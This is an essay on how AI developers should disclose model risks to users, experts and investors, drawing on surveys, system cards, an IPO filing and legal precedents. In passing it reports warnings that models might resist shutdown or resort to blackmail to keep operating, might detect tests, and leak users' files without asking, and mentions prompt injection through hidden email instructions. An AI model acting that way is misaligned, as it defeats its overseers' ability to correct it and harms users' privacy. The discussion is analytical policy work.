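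Experts and the public have different opinions about AI, though it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from knowledge. Loakman and Lin surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI). Among the public, 74% strongly believed that AI systems are incapable of creativity, compared with 32% of practitioners. Some of the public may not have seen what recent models can produce. But people who agree about what a model does can still disagree about whether it is creative, because "creativity" can mean making something new or can require an intention behind the work. Most respondents were in Europe, and Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university email lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange website, so the results can't represent any one country.

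Some systems are unavailable even to people willing to pay for them. Axios reports that Anthropic restricts Mythos to a few trusted organisations, and that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners. People without access can't correct their views of such a system by trying it, so they have to rely on what the developer, its partners or outside testers say about it.

### Overestimating AI

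People can also overestimate AI. The 2% in Kelley and colleagues' survey who said that it never makes mistakes were wrong. It's harder to judge the 18% who said it rarely does, because the rate depends on the task. A chatbot might rarely make mistakes when tidying up emails but often make them when asked for legal precedents.

Li and colleagues quote a participant who said, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based". Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked AI's answers at first but stopped after it had been right for a while. This could be over-reliance (trusting an AI system's output more than its accuracy justifies) or a reasonable response to a good record. But someone who has only asked easy questions has learned little about how the system handles hard ones.

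Neither survey compared people's trust with how accurate the AI was on the tasks they gave it, so neither can show how common over-reliance is. Li and colleagues found that 54.8% of the explanations people gave for their opinions of AI's capabilities were entirely positive, but people who are pleased with a tool may still know its faults.

The same person can overestimate AI in one way and underestimate it in another. She might trust a chatbot's answer about the dose of a medicine but doubt that an AI agent could break into a company's network. A notice that AI can make mistakes helps with the first error but not the second, and it might make the second worse if she concludes that a system that gets simple facts wrong can't be dangerous.

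### Dangers that developers have found

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

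His comment is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that people rarely mention malicious use. The questions may explain the difference, since a pollster who asks about a danger reminds people of it, while a scenario about recipes does not. Opinions may also have changed in the year between the two surveys. But the worry had also appeared earlier, outside the United States. Loakman and Lin cite a 2023 survey of 122 members of the German public in which cybersecurity was the most critical concern, based on how risky and how likely people thought each outcome was.

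People can worry about a danger without knowing anything a developer has found. A poll would count someone who fears AI because of *The Terminator* the same way as someone who fears it because she has read a system card closely. People can also know a good deal about a danger and not be very worried by it.

The likelihood people assign to a risk also depends on how researchers describe it. Li and colleagues cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues in which people considered most chatbot risks unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. Li and colleagues' own participants thought most of the failures and harms were likely, and the researchers suspect this is because they presented the risks in everyday stories. Even so, participants tended to think physical harms were less likely than other kinds, perhaps because some expected people to take more care when more is at stake.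 One participant had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a friend with a nut allergy, since a mistake could be fatal.

When Li and colleagues asked participants who should deal with the dangers of AI, 48.9% named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, and 11.6% named users. Few named researchers, auditors or oversight boards, although these are the people most likely to read and understand a 200-page system card. Li and colleagues think this may be because such groups get little media attention.

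These studies don't show whether people know what the cards contain. Kelley and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Loakman and Lin collected their answers in 2025, and Pew did so in February 2026, so none of them could have asked about the incidents in cybersecurity tests that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate in August 2026. Li and colleagues came closest to asking about incidents when they asked participants whether they had heard of real situations like the one in their scenario. But the scenarios involved things like invented legal precedents and leaked addresses, and a participant could answer "yes" without knowing about any particular case.

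A survey about specific findings would also have to allow for guessing. Suppose 60% of people correctly answered "yes" when asked whether instructions hidden in an email can take over an AI agent. If everyone who didn't know guessed, and half of them guessed right, only 20% knew the answer. The other 40% were the lucky half of the 80% who guessed.

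## The case that developers must tell users directly

Developers learn things from testing their models that customers have no practical way to find out for themselves. The main argument for telling users directly starts from this unequal knowledge:

1. The developer knows of a risk.
2. Users can't learn of it at reasonable cost.
3. The risk bears on what they would choose to do.
4. The developer can feasibly tell them about it.
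5. So the developer owes them the information, in a form they can use.

The first four statements describe a situation, and the fifth is about what someone ought to do about it. A moral principle has to connect them, roughly that people who supply something dangerous should tell others about the danger before they choose, if they can easily do so. Most people accept this about someone selling a car with failing brakes. They might expect less of a neighbour who knew about the brakes, because he didn't offer the car and won't profit from the sale. An AI developer is in the seller's position, since it built the model, put it on the market and gains when people use it.

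The argument can succeed for one danger and fail for another, so it helps to go through it with a particular danger in mind.

### A personal risk

An AI agent can share a user's files without asking her. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a policy of asking for approval made unauthorized transactions rarer but left data leaks about as common, at 4.5%. OpenAI measured and published that rate, so it knew of the risk.

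The user could find the figure in the system card for free, but only if she knew the card existed and where to look. Her own experience would be a poor guide. Suppose each task she gave the agent had a 4.5% chance of causing a leak, as in OpenAI's deliberately hard tests. About four in ten users who gave it 20 independent tasks would have no leak, and they might conclude their files were safe. Others would have had a leak without noticing, because a file can go to the wrong person without anything appearing on the screen.

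Whether the risk affects her choices depends on what she uses the agent for. Doctors face a similar question when they decide which risks of an operation to mention, and some American courts have given them a test. *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) concerned a 19-year-old whose surgeon had not told him that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant. By that standard, a therapist who keeps notes about her clients on her computer should be told about the leaks, whereas someone who uses the agent to compare toasters has little reason to care. A surgeon can ask a patient about her circumstances, but OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it would have to say which uses the risk affects and let people work out whether they are affected.

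OpenAI could easily warn the user when she connects her files. The warning could be 15 words long: "The agent may ask before it buys something but still share a file without asking." Experiments on warnings would have to test whether she would read it or act on it, but otherwise the argument for telling users directly works well here.

It makes sense to extend the duty to disclose to risks that the developer has good reason to suspect but hasn't confirmed. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that the effects of regular use on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are not yet fully understood, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company can't say how often harm occurs, but it could tell users what it told investors, and a parent deciding how long a child may spend with a chatbot would want to know. But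 a cautious company can suspect almost anything, and if it lists every suspicion, the parent will struggle to find the one that concerns her child. Disclosure therefore needs a threshold based on how bad the harm would be and how good the evidence is.

### A public risk

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The developer knows what the model did in the tests but much less about the chance of an attack, which also depends on what criminals are planning and how well the hospital protects its systems.

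The tests have limits too. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic's admission to investors that models may be aware of its tests, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". NDTV Profit reports that the company also can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. The developer still knows more than its users do, but it may be unable to tell them how likely the attack is, which is what they would most like to know.

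Users are even less able to discover this risk themselves than the risk to their files. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and letters will never see it attack a network. Developers also withhold some of their most capable models from the public, so users couldn't test those even if they knew how.

The argument fails when it comes to choice. A patient can't make the hospital safer by cancelling her ChatGPT subscription, because the criminal would still have the same tool. She might want to cancel anyway, just as some people refuse to buy cosmetics tested on animals even though one lost sale probably saves no animals. The information would then matter to her choice, but this only gives the developer a reason to inform customers who care about such things. It gives no reason to inform a patient who isn't a customer.

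OpenAI's short safety overview for Astra shows that a developer can describe a model's hacking ability in words most adults could follow. But a detailed account might help criminals, which would make it an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information). A developer can often avoid this risk by telling the public what a model can do without explaining how to make it do so.

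### Risks that people did not choose

The patient who isn't a customer could still complain that someone put her in danger without asking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar complaint when he warned that AI companies are gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026).

The complaint leads to a second argument. People have a claim to a say in serious risks that others impose on them, and the developer imposes such a risk by releasing the model. People can't have a say in a risk they don't know about, so the developer owes them an account of it, whether or not they use its product.

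Some would reply that a risk wrongs nobody unless it turns into harm, so the patient loses nothing if no attack happens. John Oberdiek, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009) that imposing a risk is like setting a trap. Even if nobody steps in it, people have fewer safe places to walk. The comparison fits the agent with access to files well, because a user who is warned can avoid the trap. It fits the hospital less well, because patients can't avoid a cyberattack even if they are warned. They can only object to the risk or ask for something in return.

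In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but argues that exposure is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from having roads. An AI developer could make a similar argument for a model that helps criminals attack hospitals but also helps hospitals find their own security flaws. Whether a hospital patient gains overall is partly a question of fact, and she needs to know both the risks and the benefits to answer it.

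Medicine usually relies on informed consent, in which the patient hears about the risks and may then refuse. This can't work for a whole population. If everyone exposed to a model's risks had to agree to them, a single refusal would stop the release, and the same rule would stop most new roads and airports. Hansson made this objection in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). He also argued that nobody can draw up an accurate list of the people a large project will affect, and that asking for consent means asking people to accept a decision others have already made, when they may want to take part in making it.

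These objections defeat the demand that everyone consent, but people can have a say without having a veto. People who live near a proposed airport can speak at a hearing, write to a councillor and vote, and still lose. They can only do this well if they know about the airport before the council approves it. System cards serve this purpose poorly because developers usually publish them with the model, after deciding to release it. They also focus on the model itself, whereas a voter would want to know who gains from it, who it puts at risk and what a government could do.

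One argument for developers telling voters directly, and not only the officials who act for them, is that voters need to know enough to judge whether those officials are doing their job. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies, presumably without having read a system card, so people can form a general view without the details. But a legislator can't learn from that result whether those people would accept slower releases of new models in return for fewer attacks.

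### Who supports telling people directly

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of candour. He published a long essay on AI's dangers in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he is optimistic that people will cope with powerful AI, but only if AI leaders and government are candid with them and take the threats more seriously. Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului* reports that he had earlier told CBS News that AI companies could end up like the makers of cigarettes or opioids, which knew of dangers and didn't talk about them. His comparison is close to the argument from unequal knowledge, because he is criticising companies for keeping quiet about what they knew.

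Amodei writes on his website that Anthropic at first favoured laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents, so that "the public and the scientific community" would have a better view of the risks. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that developers test their models in four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results, though it added that transparency alone is not sufficient. A developer could do most of this in a 200-page system card, so supporting these measures does not imply supporting a plain account of the risks for users.

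A New Republic article goes further, concluding that users "deserve the same warning" as investors, along with a federal safety standard. Its author, who works at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Anthropic treats ordinary customers both as a way to win business clients and as test subjects.

Deciding what the warning should contain is a separate problem. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that lists of AI risks look objective but reflect people's choices about what to name and measure. They also think technical language draws attention away from people's rights and from who should answer for harm. If they are right, rewriting a system card in plain language would not be enough, because the plain version would omit the same things.

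### What Anthropic told investors

The comparison with investors is useful because Anthropic has already described many of these dangers to them. On October 26, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover "risk factors", meaning things that could cause investors to lose money. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press story.

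American securities rules also govern how companies write these pages. The SEC's Rule 421(d) requires plain English in the cover pages, the summary and the risk factors. In those parts, a company must substantially follow six principles:

- short sentences
- definite, concrete, everyday words
- the active voice
- tables or bullet points for complex material, wherever possible
- no legal jargon or highly technical business terms
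- no multiple negatives

A related rule requires a summary of no more than two pages if the risk factors are longer than 15.

Some of what Anthropic told investors would interest any user. CBS News reports warnings that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep operating, and that criminals might use them to develop weapons. The New Republic found a warning that children may be more susceptible to harmful content. Other risks matter mainly to shareholders, such as those involving the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, which Nolan (2026) lists in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

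Companies should inform users for much the same reasons they should inform investors. A company knows more about its business than outsiders can find out, and they need some of that knowledge before deciding whether to buy. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, trace the American disclosure system to the crash of 1929, after which Congress created the SEC. They argue that disclosure turns a company's private knowledge into "publicly verifiable facts", which auditors, banks and journalists can then use. Someone who puts $100 into Anthropic's shares can expect a plain-English account of what might go wrong. It is hard to see why someone who trusts Claude with her medical records should get less, particularly as Anthropic has already written much of the material.

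However, Anthropic wrote its risk factors for investors, so it describes the dangers as costs to the company. Boston 25 News quotes a passage about models developing too quickly for adequate safety measures, which warns that this "could adversely affect our business". A patient who read the filing would learn that cyberattacks could expose Anthropic to lawsuits, but she wants to know whether a cyberattack could stop her operation from going ahead.

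Investors can also avoid the risk by not buying the shares. The comparison is therefore stronger for personal risks than for public ones.

Strauss and O'Reilly disagree with Anthropic about which dangers belong in a filing. They would leave out runaway superintelligence and concentrate on risks that come from competing for profit and market share. For example, they fear that AI companions will hold people's attention as social media does. That risk affects users personally, so their prospectus might be more useful to an ordinary user than one about extinction.

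### A Public Risk Statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to write a second document, alongside its IPO filing, on how its products could harm people who own no shares. He calls it a "Public Risk Statement" in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026).

Much of the material would come from the Register of AI Risks & Remedies, which he assembled with the charity Oxfam. Its 103 entries record who was harmed by AI and whether remedies were ready. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through over-reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content.

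Chakravorti is especially concerned about work. He found that Anthropic's filing mentions over-reliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. A Public Risk Statement would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. According to UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*, it would also explain how people use the products, who might suffer harm, who is responsible and how to seek compensation. One of his examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit paid $300,000 after a false facial recognition match led police to arrest him.

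Chakravorti bases the proposal partly on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit of the wider public. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to state periodically how they have served the people their conduct materially affects. He thinks Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results.

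The proposal would fill a gap, since a notice that Claude can make mistakes doesn't tell an injured person where to go for help. But it only partly answers the argument from unequal knowledge. Chakravorti drew the Register from investigations, court proceedings, media and technical reports, so its contents are largely public already. Several of his examples also involve systems that Anthropic didn't make. To correct the imbalance between the company and its users, the statement would also need to include what Anthropic has learned from its own tests and from watching how people use Claude. It would also need to appear where users would see it, and they wouldn't see a second filing with a regulator.

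### Replies to the comparison with investors

Critics of the comparison can point out that long lists of risks are routine. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls the filing "a fair example of the genre", though it perhaps goes a bit further than usual. An investor who loses money has a weaker complaint if the company warned her, so companies have a legal motive to list many risks, and the number of pages is poor evidence of candour.

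Developers may have a motive to say less to the public. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Failure-to-warn law, under which a maker can be liable for not giving adequate notice of a danger, might push developers to disclose more. But a company that expects its warnings to investors to protect it, and its warnings to the public to bring lawsuits, will tend to be more forthcoming with investors.

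Few people read such documents. At 240 words a minute, Anthropic's 69,800 words on risk would take nearly five hours to read. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing closely, calls these documents mostly repetitive boilerplate that "no one will read", though he thinks the important parts deserve attention.

Failing to read a developer's disclosures matters more for users than for investors. If professional investors read a filing and sell their shares, the price falls, so even an investor who has read nothing pays a price that reflects the bad news. Users don't have this protection, because a chatbot subscription costs the same whether its agent leaks files in 0.5% of tasks or 5%. To inform users, a developer would have to write something much shorter than the filing and show it to them before they took the risk.

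Mowshowitz also criticizes Anthropic for playing the danger down "quite a lot". He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment issues as ordinary problems, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. Reuters, as cited by Hindustan Times, found the warning extraordinary because few if any companies have ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction. Both could be right, since Reuters was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with the danger as he sees it.

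The Los Angeles Times quotes a sentence from Anthropic that gives Mowshowitz some support. In it, the company warns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". The sentence leaves out who might be irresponsible, how likely the catastrophe is and when it might happen. Amodei was more specific in September. Boston 25 News reports that he thinks AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet within six to 12 months. Users who saw only the first warning would know less about the danger than people who had heard Amodei speak.

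## The case for informing experts and officials instead of everyone

A developer could accept that it must disclose the dangers it knows of but deny that it must disclose them to every user. On this view, it owes disclosure to intermediaries, such as regulators, auditors, researchers and journalists, who read technical disclosures on the public's behalf. They can check a finding, act on it and tell the public what it needs to know.

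Food safety generally relies on inspectors, rather than diners, to read laboratory counts of the bacteria in a restaurant's kitchen. If the counts are too high, an inspector can close the kitchen, which protects even diners who have never heard of the bacteria.

The argument is strongest for public risks. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can exploit a flaw in software that hospitals use. The software's maker can fix the flaw, and a regulator might get the developer to delay the release, but a patient can do neither. If a notice about the flaw took one minute to read, ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would spend 15 million hours reading it, or about 7,500 working years, and almost none of them could fix the flaw. Many people also seem to expect officials to handle such problems, since Li and colleagues' participants named governments and regulators far more often than they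 named users.

Experts and ordinary users also need different documents. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI systems and 21 empirical studies. They concluded that no single form of documentation can serve every group equally well, and that long technical reports are valuable to AI researchers but may be inaccessible to people without technical training. This is as good a reason to write separate documents for the public as it is to write system cards for experts.

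### Who plays the doctor?

American law has a similar arrangement for prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker generally meets its duty to warn patients by giving their doctors adequate information about the drug's dangers. The doctor understands the drug and knows the patient, so she can weigh the risks and explain the ones that matter.

Giving system cards to experts instead of users requires an intermediary who can act on the information for the user, as a doctor does for a patient. Some settings have one. An employer's IT department can decide whether an agent may open customers' files, and a school can choose which chatbot its pupils use. It makes sense to give these intermediaries the details, because they control how people use the model. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at home has no such intermediary. Unlike a doctor, who can refuse to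 write a prescription, a journalist who has read the system card doesn't know what that person is asking and can't stop them from relying on the answer.

The doctrine has an exception for patients in a similar situation. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, quotes the rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A drug maker must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health-care providers won't be in a position to reduce the risk. In 1968, a federal court held that a polio vaccine manufacturer had a duty to directly warn people who received the vaccine at mass immunization clinics, where no doctor weighed the risks and benefits for each of them. A person using a chatbot alone is more like a patient at one of those clinics than one in a doctor's office, so the medical analogy supports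 warning her directly about personal risks.

*Perez* was about the advertising of Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implant under the skin of the upper arm. Wyeth distributed it in the United States. The women who sued said that Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan* without mentioning that removal could cause pain and permanent scarring. The court decided that a company that uses mass marketing to influence patients' choice of drug should not be "unqualifiedly relieved" of its duty to warn them. In 2007, West Virginia's highest court went further and declined to adopt the doctrine at all, largely because such advertising had grown, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2008).

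Most courts did not follow New Jersey. Law360's *The Learned Intermediary Renaissance* (2016) reported that no other state had recognized an advertising exception by March 2016. The Supreme Court of Arizona had just refused to recognize one in *Watts v. Medicis Pharmaceutical Corporation* (2016), a case about acne medication.

These refusals don't help a chatbot developer much, even as an analogy. The trial court in *Perez* had sided with Wyeth because a doctor still has to decide whether the drug suits the patient, even if advertisements have made the patient want it. A developer that sells directly to people at home can't make that argument, because no doctor decides whether the product suits them.

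### Information hazards

Telling everyone about a danger could also make it worse. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can cause harm. Three of his categories are useful here:

- **Data hazard:** specific data create a risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea creates a risk even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb might be enough for a capable team.
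- **Attention hazard:** drawing attention to an idea or data creates a risk, even if the material is already public.

There are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to find an effective one. Widespread worry about a particular method narrows the search by drawing attention to it.

Suppose ChatGPT displayed the line "This model can help people break into computer networks". The line isn't a data hazard, because it contains no instructions, but it might make a bored teenager who had only used the chatbot for homework want to try. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users took the line as a suggestion, that would be 900 people. Far fewer of those people would see the same fact in a system card.

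One reply is that a plain-language notice only needs to say that a capability exists, not how to use it. A user should know that instructions hidden in an email can take over her agent, so that she can keep the agent away from her inbox, but she has no use for the exact wording of a successful attack. Security staff need that wording to block the attack, but a developer can send it to them privately, and some statutes let developers redact sensitive details from what they publish.

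The distinction reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it. As Bostrom points out, showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it. A description can also be specific enough to serve as a hint. An attacker learns almost nothing from "it can break into computer networks", but he learns where to start from "it is especially good at attacking this brand of hospital pump". A public notice should therefore name the general kind of harm and leave out the target.

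Developers have often announced the capability anyway. OpenAI described Astra's hacking ability in its public safety overview, where any serious attacker could find it. Leaving it out of the chat window would mainly keep the information from people who weren't looking for it, most of whom are harmless. The teenager is still a problem, but a developer that thinks a single sentence could prompt him to act should probably worry about whether its safeguards would stop him.

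Bostrom catalogues the harms information can cause, without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits. He does not argue for a general policy of secrecy, and he thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it didn't exist. Clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher* in the 1980s and turned a book Bostrom calls rather dull into a bestseller. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

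Companies can overestimate how much secrecy their security requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 measures of openness, one of which was whether they described how they prevent the theft of their models. Eight did, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information. The researchers believe a company can describe its protections in this much detail with little or no loss of security.

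### Conditions, uncertainty, competitors and alarm

Test results depend on conditions that short texts tend to leave out. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 68 papers on how developers and researchers report test results, notes that scores can vary significantly with how the tester prompts the model. An expert would know to ask about the prompting but might not get an answer, because the review also found that essential details are often missing or scattered across several sources.

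Their own proposal is a short, standard form that lists each score with the test, the metric and the prompting method. On the form for a small model called OLMo 2, a note beside the score of 85.1 on a mathematics test shows that the model was given eight worked examples. A fixed form also makes omissions obvious. On the form for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, every box for safety tests and outside risk assessments contains "N.A". A notice in a chat window has less room but needs fewer numbers, and a few words such as "in coding tests" are often enough to stop readers from applying a result too widely.

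Early results can also be wrong, as Astra's medical scores were until OpenAI corrected them. An expert can ask for a doubtful test to be rerun, but users who get a false alarm may ignore the next warning, so it makes sense to tell experts first. That doesn't justify never telling users, or always making them wait for certainty. If an agent appears to be leaking files, a user can disconnect it for a week while the developer repeats the test, and she loses very little if the first result was wrong.

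Competitors might benefit from disclosure too. Bostrom describes the hazard of another firm obtaining a company's intellectual property and weakening its position. This is a reasonable concern about training data and computing power, and Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially secretive about both. But users don't need to know about either to use a chatbot safely. Publishing how often an agent leaks files won't show a rival's engineers how to build a better one. It might help the rival's sales staff, but customers who leave because of the leaks are using the information as they should.

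Even the concern about training has limits. IBM received credit for all 34 of the index's measures of how a company builds its model, including its data, computing power and costs. IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million.

The last worry is that warnings will scare people away from useful tools. Someone who relies on a chatbot to understand letters from the hospital would be worse off if an exaggerated warning made her stop. But most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were already worried about AI, so saying little in the chat window hasn't kept people calm. More detail might reassure some of them. Bostrom observes that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the best response may then be to provide more. Some users may still decide to stop after reading an accurate account, but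 that isn't a good reason to keep it from them.

### Access, time and independence

The bigger problem with relying on experts and officials is that they may be unable to do the job, which requires access to the evidence, time to study it and enough independence to report what they find.

It isn't clear how many people read system cards, but some readers publish what they find, including bloggers such as Mowshowitz and Willison, researchers at Simula, and journalists at outlets such as The Decoder. Their work is useful, but none of them has the authority to stop a developer from offering an unsafe model.

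Wan and colleagues' index gives the best picture of what such readers receive. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it predates the cards for Fable 5.1 and Astra. These are some of the disclosures they looked for:

| Disclosure | Developers that made it, out of 13 |
|---|---:|
| Results of capability tests, when the model came out | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
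| Results of risk tests, when the model came out | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of the outside parties it hired to assess risk | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Overlap between training data and test questions matters because a model trained on the questions can score high without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. An expert reading the 12 sets of capability results had no adequate figures on this overlap from any company.

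Four companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published risk results with their models, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help companies sell their models, while risk results could expose them to lawsuits. Outsiders also can't confirm that published results are accurate unless they can repeat the tests.

Reading what companies do publish takes a long time. Six of the 13 developers, including Anthropic, didn't submit a report to the index, so the researchers gathered the information themselves, which took weeks of expert work. They also had an AI agent do the same search. For each company, the agent found material the researchers had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 measures, and missed material they had found on eight. Agents could make this work much cheaper, but experts still had to check the results, because some of what the agent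 found only looked relevant. The index took a year to produce, and when it came out in December 2025, some of the models it covered were no longer their developers' newest.

Independence is difficult partly because researchers need the companies' cooperation. The index team sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 measures, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. This brought out more information, but a score also partly reflects how much effort a company put into replying. Developers also hire from the small group of people qualified to assess them. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a role at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalized the scores before then and he had no further involvement.

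The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but it probably relies on the same evidence. The drop is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine of the 100 measures stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and received a lower score.

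Participation rates are better evidence that companies have become less cooperative. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. The team contacted somewhat different companies each year, but Anthropic and Mistral, which had both prepared their own reports in 2024, left the researchers to prepare them in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

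Intermediaries can get information that users couldn't. In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 measures each, and Wan and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act incorporated parts of the first edition. There is less evidence that such work makes AI safer. Winecoff and Bogen found limited empirical evidence directly linking documentation to better governance, and many of the studies they reviewed examined how practitioners write and use documents rather than how the documents affect the public.

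The information also has to reach the people it concerns. In 2023 and 2024, the index's risk disclosure measures covered whether laypeople could understand a developer's list of risks. The 2025 definitions of the five risk measures don't mention this, so a developer could get full marks on them with an account that only experts can follow.

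## The case for safer products instead of warnings

Telling users or experts about a danger does not make the product safer. Someone still has to act on the information. On the third view, the developer should usually do so, because only the developer can change the product.

The probes that made prompt injection attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 much less successful in Anthropic's coding test also protect people who have never heard of prompt injection. To get the same protection from a warning, a user would have to check every web page for an attacker's hidden instructions before her agent read it.

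### Who has to avoid the harm

A warning shifts the work of avoiding harm from the developer to the user. The developer can fix a fault once for everyone, whereas a warning requires each user to be careful every time, even though she may not know when the model is going wrong. Double-checking also uses up some of the time she hoped to save, or all of it if checking an answer takes as long as finding it herself.

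A warning can also let the company shift blame to the user. If someone relies on a false answer about her medicine, the company can point to the warning, even if it expected most people to ignore it.

But the developer isn't always the right party to prevent a harm. Economists who study law often ask who could have prevented it most easily, and sometimes that is the user. When a cook asks a chatbot for a recipe, only she knows that her friend has a nut allergy, and she can read the label on the cereal in a few seconds. A developer could rule out the mistake by making its chatbot refuse all requests for recipes, but that would take a useful feature away from everyone else.

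### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard, then guard against whatever they can't remove, and warn only about what remains. ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, uses this order.

An office paper shredder has a slot too narrow for a finger, a switch that stops the motor when someone opens the machine, and a label warning about neckties and long hair. The narrow slot protects even a tired worker or a child who can't read, while the label helps only people who read it and remember it when they lean over the machine.

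For an agent that handles email, the developer could remove the hazard by giving the agent no access to the inbox, or reduce it by letting the agent read messages but not send them. Probes would guard against attacks, and a warning would cover those that still get through. The stronger measures make the agent less useful, since it can't answer email without access to the inbox.

Some measures are hard to classify as either a safer design or a warning. When an agent asks for approval before it buys something, the request is a safeguard, but it works only if the user reads it. Someone who approves 50 harmless requests in a row may approve the next one without reading it.

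Ranking safer design above warnings doesn't justify staying silent until engineers finish a fix. If the fix will take three months, users need a warning now.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider attack mandated disclosure, in which the law requires one party to give another standard information to help the recipient choose. Ben-Shahar's summary is that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The book grew out of an article, and their 2010 draft, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, contains much of the argument.

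They distinguish two problems of quantity, overload and accumulation. Overload occurs when a single disclosure contains more than people can take in. For example, the Miranda warning that American police give to suspects averages 96 words, while a researcher they cite thinks people can probably process fewer than 75. Accumulation occurs because people must divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive and everything else they want to do. Lawmakers consider disclosures one at a time, so they seldom notice the total. Bubb, in *TMI?*, a review of the book, compares this to overgrazing on a common.

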